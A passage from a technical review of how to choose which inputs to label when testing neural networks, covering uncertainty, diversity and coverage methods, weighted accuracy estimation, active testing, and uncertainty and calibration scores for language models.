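| IMDB | 66.2% | 73.5% |

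Li and colleagues report much lower figures, from 49% to 61% for six surprise methods across all their settings. They used the coverage version and added inputs greedily, so their results provide little evidence about raw surprise. With 1,000 intervals, as in Weiss and Tonella's experiments, at most 1,000 inputs can add coverage, and the order of the rest is arbitrary.

For retraining, though, Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between raw distance-based surprise and the uncertainty scores.

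### Geometric diversity and core-sets

Coverage and surprise start from the network's activations. Geometric diversity instead compares the inputs in a set with each other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues extract features from every image with VGG-16 and rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the rows of a matrix F are the feature vectors of the images in a set S, then

$$\text{GD}(S) = \det\left(F F^{T}\right)$$

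The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two images with two features, the shape is a parallelogram, so the determinant is its squared area. The similar fours A and B from the example have features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), so the area is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the diversity is 0.0081. A and D, the flagged 1, give an area of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.71 and a diversity of 0.50.

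Adding an exact copy of an image makes the volume zero. The volume is also zero when there are more chosen images than features, so the method needs many features when the budget is large. The volume grows with the length of the feature vectors, so images with high feature values score higher even if they are no more varied.

Geometric diversity does not depend on the network under test, so it works even if that network is inaccurate. The 2021 study found that sets with higher geometric diversity contained more fault types, whereas coverage was not correlated with the number of fault types. However, a measure built on image features does not apply to other kinds of data, and *TopoMap* argues that diversity measures are necessarily specific to one domain.

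Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese proposed for retraining in 2018, aims to represent the whole pool. It looks for a set S of k inputs such that no input in the pool is far from its nearest chosen one:

$$\min_{S}\; \max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S} \lVert a(x) - a(s)\rVert$$

Finding the exact solution takes too much computation, so the usual method is greedy. Each step adds the input farthest from its nearest chosen or already labelled neighbour. This is the diversity rule that picked A, D and G in the example. If the network behaves similarly on nearby inputs, learning the chosen ones well should mean doing well on the rest, though the method often picks outliers.

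### Hybrid methods for finding faults

The simplest hybrids spread the labels over different kinds of uncertain input. Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritisation, or MCP, does this with the class probabilities alone:

1. For each input, note the most probable class and the runner-up.
2. Put inputs with the same pair of classes in the same group. A ten-class network has up to 90 groups.
3. Rank the inputs in each group by how close the runner-up's probability is to the top one.
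4. Take about the same number of labels from the top of every group.

In the seven-digit example, A, B and C would all fall into the "9, then 4" group, and MCP would select one of them before moving on to other groups. MCP treats every pair of classes alike, so it can waste labels on pairs the network never confuses.

Adaptive test selection, or ATS, adds inputs one at a time. It measures how much the pattern of each input's output probabilities differs from those already in the chosen set, and adds the input that contributes most, favouring uncertain ones. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) reports that ATS beat every alternative tested at finding faults and improving networks, but those alternatives were various kinds of neuron coverage. In Li and colleagues' study, ATS had a higher APFD than MaxP in only 3 of 18 settings, all of them image pools with adversarial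 inputs. On clean Fashion-MNIST images it scored 69.3%, compared with 83.7% for MaxP. It is also slow on large tasks, taking 43 minutes on ImageNet-100.

Robust test selection (RTS) uses the output probabilities to divide the pool into suspicious inputs, inputs that the network probably classifies correctly, and noise. As *CAFD* (2026) describes it, the tester labels the suspicious inputs first, then the probably correct ones, and the noise last. Within each group, a score based on the probabilities also encourages variety. Labeling the noise last should keep the tester from using the budget on images too damaged for anyone to label.

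DATIS, or distance-aware test input selection, replaces the output probabilities with evidence from the training data and then removes near-duplicates. For a new input x, it finds the k nearest training inputs and gives each one, t, a weight that shrinks with distance. The support for class c is that class's share of the total weight:

$$p^*_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, y(t)=c} e^{-\lVert a(x)-a(t)\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\lVert a(x)-a(t)\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

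Here y(t) is the true class of t, and τ sets how fast the weights shrink with distance. The uncertainty score is the highest support for any other class divided by the support for the predicted class. Suppose the network predicts "dog", τ is 1, and the three nearest training images are a cat at squared distance 0.5 and dogs at squared distances 1 and 2. Their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. Cats have 55% of the support and dogs 45%, so the score is about 1.2. A score above 1 means another class has more support among the neighbours than the predicted one.

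The second stage goes down the ranking and removes inputs that lie too close to others. *RiskBlend* (2026), which adapts the method to tabular data, explains that similar inputs may expose the same fault. Li and colleagues left out this stage when they compared complete rankings, so diversity did not contribute to the high APFD they report for DATIS on DBPedia. With both stages, DATIS also found more faults than DuFP on DBPedia when the number of labels was limited.

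DeepGD, the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, searches for a whole set at once, using a genetic algorithm:

1. Create 700 random sets of k inputs.
2. Sort each set by Gini score and combine pairs of sets by joining the most uncertain part of one to the most uncertain part of the other.
3. In some sets, find the 2% of inputs with the lowest Gini scores, and replace the half of these that add least to geometric diversity with random inputs.
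4. Score each set by its average Gini score and its geometric diversity, and keep the best.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Among the sets that no other set beats on both scores, choose the one closest to the highest values reached on each.

SETS ("simple yet effective test selection") aims for a similar balance with less computation. It first uses uncertainty to narrow the pool, then builds the set step by step from the remaining inputs, weighing uncertainty against diversity. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its running time rises sharply with the number of labels and it is designed for small budgets.

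### Do diverse choices find more fault types?

APFD does not measure the variety of the faults found, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted fault types. Their score is test-relative coverage calculated with fault types instead of faults, so its maximum is 100%. The table shows their results averaged over six pairs of network and dataset.

| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
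| Random choice | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 14% | 24% | 31% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 27% | 39% | 49% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| ATS | 43% | 54% | 67% |
| Gini score | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| MaxP | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |

MaxP, which ignores diversity, found far more fault types than coverage or surprise at every budget. The results for random choice help to explain why. The six networks get about 14% of the test images wrong, so 100 random images contain only about 14 faults, and these belonged to about 12 types, with very little repetition. The images with the lowest MaxP contain many more faults, so they cover more types even though some repeat.

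Inputs chosen by uncertainty also repeat one another less than the argument for diversity suggests. On the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, labelling the 100 images chosen by MaxP revealed 55 types of fault, so at most 45 of the images were correct predictions or repeats of a type already found.

DeepGD did better than MaxP in 16 of 18 comparisons and equalled it in the other two. The lead averaged 3.2 percentage points with 100 labels, which is about three more fault types, and 1.8 points with 500. Statistical tests found it significant, but there are three reasons to think that it overstates the benefit:

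- DeepGD measures diversity with the same VGG-16 features that define the fault types. It therefore spreads its choices over nearly the same space in which the researchers later count clusters, an advantage that no other method has.
- The gain depends on the details of the search. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried four variants that changed one step each, on two of the networks with 100 labels. All four found fewer types than plain MaxP had found on the same networks. With a standard way of combining sets, for example, the share fell from 40% to 31% on Fashion-MNIST, where MaxP had 39%.
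- They deliberately left some networks slightly undertrained, to leave room for improvement in the retraining experiment. The MNIST networks were 84.5% and 87.9% accurate, when 99% is normal. A network with many errors probably has more repeated ones, which favours diversity.

By contrast, in the study of adversarial inputs mentioned earlier, likelihood-based and distance-based surprise covered more fault types than the study's own method. Adversarial pools contain so many errors that finding faults is easy and variety may matter more. The study also defines fault types more broadly, by true and predicted class, so a ranking can cover most of them without finding many faults in each.

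### Choosing a batch for retraining

Repetition probably wastes more labels in retraining than in testing. Finding the same fault twice in testing wastes one label, but a developer who labels 500 near-copies and adds them to the training data has wasted most of those labels, since the network may learn the same thing from the first few. Active learning researchers call this batch redundancy. It arises because the usual methods score each input as if it were the only one to be labelled next.

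BALD ranks inputs by mutual information and scores each one separately, so it can pick redundant inputs. Suppose four settings of the network's weights are equally plausible. For one image, two settings predict "4" with certainty and the other two predict "9", so its mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69. A near-copy of the image splits the settings in the same way and also scores 0.69. A third image splits them differently and less sharply, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores 0.19. BALD picks the first two images, whose scores add up to 1.39. But the label of the first image determines the label of the second, so their joint mutual information is only 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the first and third images.

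BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proposed in 2019, fixes this by scoring the batch as a whole:

$$\text{MI}(y_1, ..., y_b; w) = H(y_1, ..., y_b) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(y_1, ..., y_b \mid w)\big]$$

H is the entropy of all the labels together, and the second term is its average when the weights w are known. BatchBALD starts with the best single input and keeps adding the one that raises the joint score most. With ten classes, a batch of five inputs has 100,000 possible combinations of labels, and each further input multiplies that number by ten. For larger batches, BatchBALD therefore has to estimate the score from samples.

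BADGE, from Ash and colleagues (2020), avoids these calculations by asking how each input would change the network:

1. Assume that the network's predicted class is correct.
2. Calculate the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training on this input would make to the weights of the last layer.
3. Pick a first input, then pick each further one at random, with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest one already chosen.

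The gradient is longer when the model is less certain. In a two-class network, it is 0.57 times the length of the last hidden layer's activations when MaxP is 0.60, but only 0.014 times that length when MaxP is 0.99. Confident inputs therefore all have gradients near zero and close to each other, so BADGE seldom picks more than a few of them. Uncertain inputs have long gradients, and BADGE picks ones that point in different directions. Neither Li and colleagues nor Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested BADGE or BatchBALD, so their studies do not show how either method compares with DeepGD or DATIS.

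Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested their hybrid, DeepGD, for retraining. They added 300 chosen images to the training data and measured accuracy on rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred and brightened or darkened copies of the test images. On average, DeepGD achieved 38% of the gain from training on all of those copies, compared with 32% for ATS, 31% for MaxP and 30% for the Gini score. Its lead over MaxP is proportionally larger here than for fault types. However, the evaluation images include altered copies of the 300 selected ones, which could slightly help every method, and the experiment has no random baseline.

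Many of these methods repeatedly compare inputs in pairs, and the computation this takes is the main obstacle to using them on large pools. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) avoids these comparisons by using a vision-language model, which learns from pairs of images and text to place both in one space. The method finds the words closest to each image in that space and measures the diversity of a set of images by how varied its words are. It also translates the tested network's features into the shared space, so the vision-language model need not process every image.

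The resulting score correlated strongly with geometric diversity on three image datasets and was 2.5 to 35 times as fast to compute. The method for selecting retraining images combines this score with Margin. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy by an average of 38% by the paper's own measure, 5.7 percentage points more than the next best methods. It also outperformed all six competing methods on the other two datasets, and choosing the images took about as long as ranking by Margin alone.

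The combination worked best when Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used Margin to choose only the first 5–20% of the images and diversity to choose the rest. Most of the training images were therefore chosen for diversity, although diversity had contributed little to finding faults. Ma and colleagues offer a possible partial explanation. They expect varied inputs to help most when a network is not yet well trained and still has general patterns to learn, and uncertain inputs to help most when it is accurate and only hard cases remain.

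## Can accuracy be estimated from the chosen inputs?

Accuracy on inputs chosen for their uncertainty is lower than accuracy on the whole pool, because networks misclassify uncertain inputs more often. The gap grows as the uncertainty scores get better at ranking errors first. Suppose two networks each get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. One has 60 of its errors among its 100 most uncertain inputs, and the other has 30. A tester who labels only each network's 100 most uncertain inputs will measure accuracies of 40% and 70%, although both networks are 90% accurate. The network with the more useful uncertainty scores will look worse.

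A tester can correct for this if they know how likely each input was to be chosen.

### Weighting each group by its size

Suppose the network gives 100 of the 1,000 inputs a low MaxP and gets 60 of them wrong, and gives the other 900 a high MaxP and gets 40 wrong. A tester who labels 50 random inputs from each group can expect 30 errors in the first and about 2.2 in the second. That is 32.2 errors in 100 labels, a raw accuracy of about 68%. The remedy is to calculate the error rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of the pool:

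$$0.1 \times \frac{30}{50} + 0.9 \times \frac{2.2}{50} \approx 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$$

This restores the true accuracy of 90%. Any split of the labels gives the correct estimate on average, as long as each group gets at least one, but some splits are more precise. The table compares five ways to split 100 labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy.

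| Labels | Errors found | Raw accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low-confidence | 60 | 40% | cannot be calculated | – |
| 90 low, 10 high | 54 | 46% | 90% | 5.8 points |
| 50 low, 50 high | 32 | 68% | 90% | 2.6 points |
| 21 low, 79 high | 16 | 84% | 90% | 2.2 points |
| 100 at random | 10 | 90% | 90% | 2.8 points |

The most precise split is 21 to 79. It follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for an error rate e. A tester would need to label about 156 random inputs to match this split's precision. The tester doesn't know the error rates in advance, so they have to guess the split.

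When 90 of the labels go to uncertain inputs, the accuracy estimate is half as precise as with random choice. Each of the ten remaining labels represents 90 inputs, so a single error among them raises the estimated error rate by nine percentage points.

### Sampling with known chances

The same correction works without groups. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that input i ends up in the sample S, and $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate for a pool of N inputs is

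$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the example, each low-confidence input had a 1/2 chance of being chosen, so each error among them counts as 2. Each high-confidence input had a 1/18 chance, so each error counts as 18. The total is 30 × 2 + 2.2 × 18, or about 100 errors in 1,000 inputs. The estimate is right on average because each input is chosen with probability $\pi_i$ and counts $1/\pi_i$ times when chosen, so on average it counts once.

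When inputs are taken strictly from the top of a ranking, the first 100 are certain to be chosen and the rest have no chance, so no weights can make the chosen inputs represent the others. A tester who labels only the 100 lowest-confidence inputs in a pool of 1,000 might find that the network gets 40 of them right. Its accuracy on the pool could be anything from 4%, if it gets all the others wrong, to 94%, if it gets them all right. Using MaxP to estimate accuracy on the rest would mean trusting the scores that the test is supposed to check.

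A tester can instead sample inputs at random but give uncertain ones a higher chance of being chosen. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods with 200 labels each. One of the simplest draws each input with a probability proportional to 1 − MaxP. On MNIST, this method found about 70 errors, compared with 15 for uniform random sampling, and both estimated accuracy about equally precisely. On CIFAR-100, where the networks were 57–66% accurate, it found 144 errors, compared with 78 for uniform random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were significantly less precise.

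Confident errors are the weak point of this kind of sampling. Suppose 1 − MaxP averages 0.05 over a pool of 1,000 inputs and the tester makes 100 draws. Drawing an error with a MaxP of 0.60 adds 0.125 percentage points to the estimated error rate, but drawing one with a MaxP of 0.999 adds 50. A given input with that MaxP would be drawn in only about one test in 500, so the estimate is still right on average over many tests, but a single test can be far off.

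One safeguard is to make some of the draws completely at random. If a fifth of the draws in this example were random, no single error could add more than five points. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced DeepEST in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). It follows the uncertainty scores with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws at random. They reported that it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, with similar precision. In their 2024 comparison, DeepEST still found the most errors on MNIST, about 80, but it was one of the two least precise methods.

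### Choosing a representative set

Grouping inputs by confidence works badly when the network's confidence is wrong. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), Li, Cao and colleagues gave 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of the pool, 40% to the next tenth and 40% to the least confident tenth. On MNIST, this method needed only 20–38% as many labels as random choice to estimate accuracy with the same precision. They then trained networks on digits with two classes swapped, for example with every 8 labelled 0 and every 0 labelled 8. For these networks, the method needed about three to four times as many labels as random choice.

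A network trained on swapped labels gets about a fifth of the digits wrong, many of them confidently. If a fifth of the predictions are wrong in every group, the accuracy estimate has 3.25 times the variance that random choice gives, close to the measured value. Most of this variance comes from the confident group, which holds 80% of the pool but gets 20% of the labels.

Their own method, cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), looks for a set that resembles the pool, whether or not the inputs are uncertain:

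1. Divide the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, and count how many inputs in the pool fall into each.
2. Label 30 random inputs.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the counts for the chosen set closest to those for the pool.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out. The accuracy on the chosen set is the estimate, with no weights.

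CES needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random choice in 20 experiments on digits, ImageNet photographs and steering angles for a self-driving car. It also worked on the networks trained with swapped labels. The reduction in labels was smallest for the most accurate digit classifier.

*Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents PACE, which is also designed to select a representative set. PACE clusters the inputs by their last-hidden-layer features, allocates labels to each cluster in proportion to its size, and picks the most typical inputs within each. It also labels some inputs that belong to no cluster, chosen to differ from one another.

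The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, over 24 pairs of network and test set.

| Labels | Random choice | CES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.80 | 4.41 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.59 |
| 180 | 2.44 | 2.63 | 1.18 |

With 100 or more labels, CES was no better than random choice. On one pair, its error fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 points between 50 and 180 labels, while random choice's error fell from 4.5 to 2.8. An error that hardly shrinks with more labels suggests a bias. The argument that CES is unbiased depends on the chosen set matching the pool exactly, but in practice the match is only approximate.

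PACE's lead is partly due to how the errors were measured. The researchers ran the other methods 50 times and reported the root mean squared error. PACE always picks the same inputs, so they ran it once and reported the absolute error, which for bell-shaped errors averages about 80% of the root mean square. PACE is also erratic, and on one pair its error rose from 0.9 points with 50 labels to 7.1 with 110. In the study of selection pitfalls described earlier, Hu and colleagues found that PACE was the most accurate of the three methods in at most 26% of cases, whichever hidden layer it used, while random choice was the most accurate in at least 38%.

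### Active testing

Active testing is random sampling in which the chances can change after every label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw one input at a time, without putting any back, and calculate

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, e_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

$M$ is the number of labelled inputs, and $e_m$ is 1 if the model got the $m$-th drawn input wrong and 0 otherwise. The method drew that input from those remaining with probability $q_m$, and $r_m$ is the probability of drawing it uniformly at random, divided by $q_m$. If every draw is uniform, every weight $v_m$ is 1 and the estimate is the plain error rate. An input drawn with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about one half when $M$ is much smaller than $N$. The estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining input has some chance of being drawn.

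Ideally, a tester would draw inputs in proportion to their actual errors. If a tester knew the 100 errors in a pool of 1,000 and drew only from them, $q_1$ would be 1/100, and a single label, with a weight of 0.1, would give the exact error rate of 10%. In practice, testers have to estimate which predictions are wrong. Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, and draw inputs in proportion to the surrogate's probability that the network is wrong. If the network serves as its own surrogate, this probability is 1 − MaxP.

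Sampling by the network's own uncertainty can give worse estimates than random choice, as sampling by entropy did for a ResNet trained on only 250 clothing images. A random forest, a much simpler model, did best as a surrogate there, probably because its mistakes differed from the ResNet's. With an ensemble of separately trained networks as the surrogate, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most of these results are for average loss, but the reduction in labels was similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10.

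Kossen and colleagues also found that mutual information, the dropout score designed to ignore ambiguous inputs, did worse than plain entropy. Ambiguous inputs matter for measuring accuracy, as they do for finding errors. Kossen and colleagues give every input a minimum chance of selection to limit the effect of confident errors on the estimate.

### Language models

Retraining a surrogate after each label takes too much computation for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) therefore put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and keep the surrogate fixed. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion, even when it chose the inputs without using the larger model's predictions.

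On classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by 25–50% compared with random choice, with a median of 32%. Random choice would need about one and a half times as many labels to match the median reduction.

In one experiment, the method did worse than random choice because some labels were wrong. The experiment used film reviews, with the 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% had the wrong label. When the model is confident and correct but the label is wrong, the prediction counts as a confident error, and it gets a large weight because the review had a low chance of being selected. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem, but a tester could do this only if every input already had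 a label.

Berrada and colleagues also offer a way to judge how reliable an estimate is from a single test. The tester repeatedly draws random sets from the weighted losses already collected, recalculates the estimate each time, and measures how much it varies. The resulting 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time.

Active testing worked less well when models wrote out full answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of the weighted estimator above on four benchmarks, and neither beat random choice. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target.

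Their alternative again weights groups by size. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then splits the labels among the groups using an approximate version of Neyman allocation. For the same precision, this needed 15–28% fewer labels than random choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30 to measure GPT-5.4's accuracy.

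In one experiment, the method's squared error was 83.7% of that from random choice. A split based on the true spread of errors in each group would have lowered it only to 82.8%, so better estimates of that spread would add little. Further gains would have to come from grouping the questions better. The benchmarks all had answers that software could check, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended writing.

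### Keeping a random sample

Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels. *Aries* (2022) reports estimates that differ from the true accuracy by 0.03 to 2.60% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and, in 96 of 128 cases, better results than methods that label selected inputs. But any such method has to assume that the network's behaviour is related to its errors in some way, and without new labels a tester can't tell when that assumption no longer holds.

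A random sample needs no such assumption, so it is safest to measure accuracy on one and label a second set of uncertain inputs to find errors. In the example pool, a tester could label 100 random inputs and the 100 with the lowest MaxP. About ten inputs would be in both sets, so the tester would label about 190 inputs and find about 64 errors, compared with 20 from 200 random labels. The random sample alone would estimate accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

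The tester can also combine the two sets. Every low-confidence input has been labelled, so the count of 60 errors there is exact. The roughly 90 high-confidence inputs in the random sample are a random tenth of the remaining 900, so each error among them counts as ten. The standard error falls to 1.9 points, the same as for 200 random labels.

The random sample has to come from the data that the network will process in use, and it has to be kept out of retraining. Developers can then use the same labels to measure the accuracy of every later version of the network. A sample of uncertain inputs is less suitable for this, because each new version is uncertain about different inputs.

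## Do the scores work for language models that generate text?

Uncertainty scores can roughly rank generated answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but testers have to redefine the scores first, and the ranking is usually less reliable than for a classifier. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. The model in effect classifies the next token, so MaxP is defined for each token but not for a whole answer.

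### What breaks

- One answer has many wordings. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, "It's Canberra" 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" 0.20 and "Sydney" 0.10. The likeliest wording has a probability of only 0.40, but the probability of the answer Canberra is 0.90.
- An answer can be partly wrong. A biography may contain twenty true statements and one false one, so the tester has to decide what counts as a fault.
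- Some commercial services don't return token probabilities.
- There is no fixed list of classes. Li and colleagues say that DuFP, which compares an input with training examples of its predicted class, cannot be applied directly to generative systems, because they have no predicted class. They expect the idea behind it to carry over.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* calls uncertainty for generative models ill-defined, even for prompts that ask for a classification, and adds that small changes to the examples in a prompt can swamp the effects under study. The usual substitutes are:

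| Score for generated text | Classifier counterpart | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence or answer-token probability | MaxP | Token probabilities |
| Disagreement among repeated samples | Dropout variance | Several answers, and a way to compare their meanings |
| Stated confidence | None | Only the ability to question the model |

### Sequence probability

The probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

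$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid s_1, ..., s_{i-1}, x)$$

In a multiple-choice test the answer can be a single token, such as "B", and its probability can be used like MaxP. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every token. A six-token sentence with a probability of 0.90 for each token gets 0.53, so it looks less certain than a one-word answer with a probability of 0.60.

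A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the six-token sentence a score equivalent to a probability of 0.90 per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report that this has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.95 each and a date has 0.20, the average is equivalent to 0.88, close to the six-token sentence's 0.90.

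### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with a different random seed each time, so that it may choose different tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model judges this.
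3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, in the same way as for class probabilities.

Suppose the ten answers about Australia are four of "Canberra", three of "It's Canberra", two of "The capital is Canberra" and one of "Sydney". The entropy of the four wordings is 1.28, but the entropy of the two meanings is 0.33. Now suppose the model is asked for the target of a cancer drug and names one protein variant five times and another five times. The entropy is 0.69 for both wordings and meanings. A tester who ranks by the entropy of wordings would check the Australia question first, but one who ranks by semantic entropy would check the drug question first.

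Sampling several answers resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but the network stays the same and only the random choice of tokens changes. For a one-token answer, the share of samples that give each token approaches its softmax probability as the number of samples grows, so the entropy of the samples approaches ordinary softmax entropy. Disagreement among samples therefore can't separate ambiguous questions from missing knowledge, a distinction that dropout variance is meant to make.

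Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores meaning and 70% for P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities did about as well as the full version.

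They also adapted the method to answers that are partly wrong. They extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions to give each claim its own score, so a tester can check single claims instead of whole biographies.

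The grouping step can go wrong. For example, when some answers gave the full date of a company's launch and others only the year, the method put them in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that the method gets weaker as answers get longer, because it ignores how far apart the groups are and how much the answers within a group vary.

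### The best score depends on the task

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four tasks: short factual answers, long factual answers, answers based on a supplied document, and refusing questions about things that don't exist. They used three older models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For a given model, the ranking of the scores on one task barely correlated with the ranking on another (average Kendall correlation of 0.09 to 0.13). Changing the model but not the task gave correlations of 0.30 to 0.71. A tester with labels from one task therefore can't assume that the best score there will work on another.

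Most scores distinguished correct short answers from incorrect ones moderately well or better, but many were close to chance on answers based on a document. For the largest model, the number of tokens in the answer predicted errors on that task best, with an AUROC of 75%, compared with 69% for the best uncertainty score. The study counted an answer as wrong if any part of it lacked support in the document, so longer answers had more chances to be wrong. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a one-sentence answer is wrong 5% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 64% of the time.

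Scores that measure distance from a reference set of examples, as surprise adequacy does for classifiers, were among the worst. One ranked in the bottom five for 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers need not look unusual, since the same model writes the right ones. Where token probabilities are available, they recommend sequence probability as a strong baseline that takes little compute.

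### Stated confidence

A tester can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high". This works with any service, and it is the only measure available for many commercial models.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with answer-token probability on multiple-choice questions. In four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, token probability had an AUROC of 62–80%, and confidence stated as a number had an AUROC of 51–68%. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of questions, so nearly all of them would tie if ranked by stated confidence.

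Kumaran then had each model choose between showing its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 16 points higher on average. Token probability predicted both about equally well. In the four models, the part of stated confidence that token probability did not explain still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 49%). A tester who has token probabilities for such a model therefore gains little by also asking the model how confident it is.

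Results are more mixed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models have already made most of the uncertain choices by the time they write the answer token. Kumaran found that stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability in four of seven comparisons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for other models.

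Recent models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then tried them all. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled nine (10%).

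Yet the ranking of the conjectures was useful, with an AUROC of 71%. Four of the 17 conjectures with the highest estimates succeeded (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 10 points, so the ranking could be much better or worse than it looks.

Other studies also find that a score's calibration and its ranking quality can differ, as they do in classifiers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) analysed 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. Token probability averaged 97% and stated confidence 55%, but their AUROCs were almost the same, at 64% and 65%. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 33% but an AUROC of 81%.

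*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability in African languages (56% against 43%) but about the same ECE in English. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both African languages and English. Earlier comparisons of the two measures disagree, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

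### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training usually makes them overconfident.

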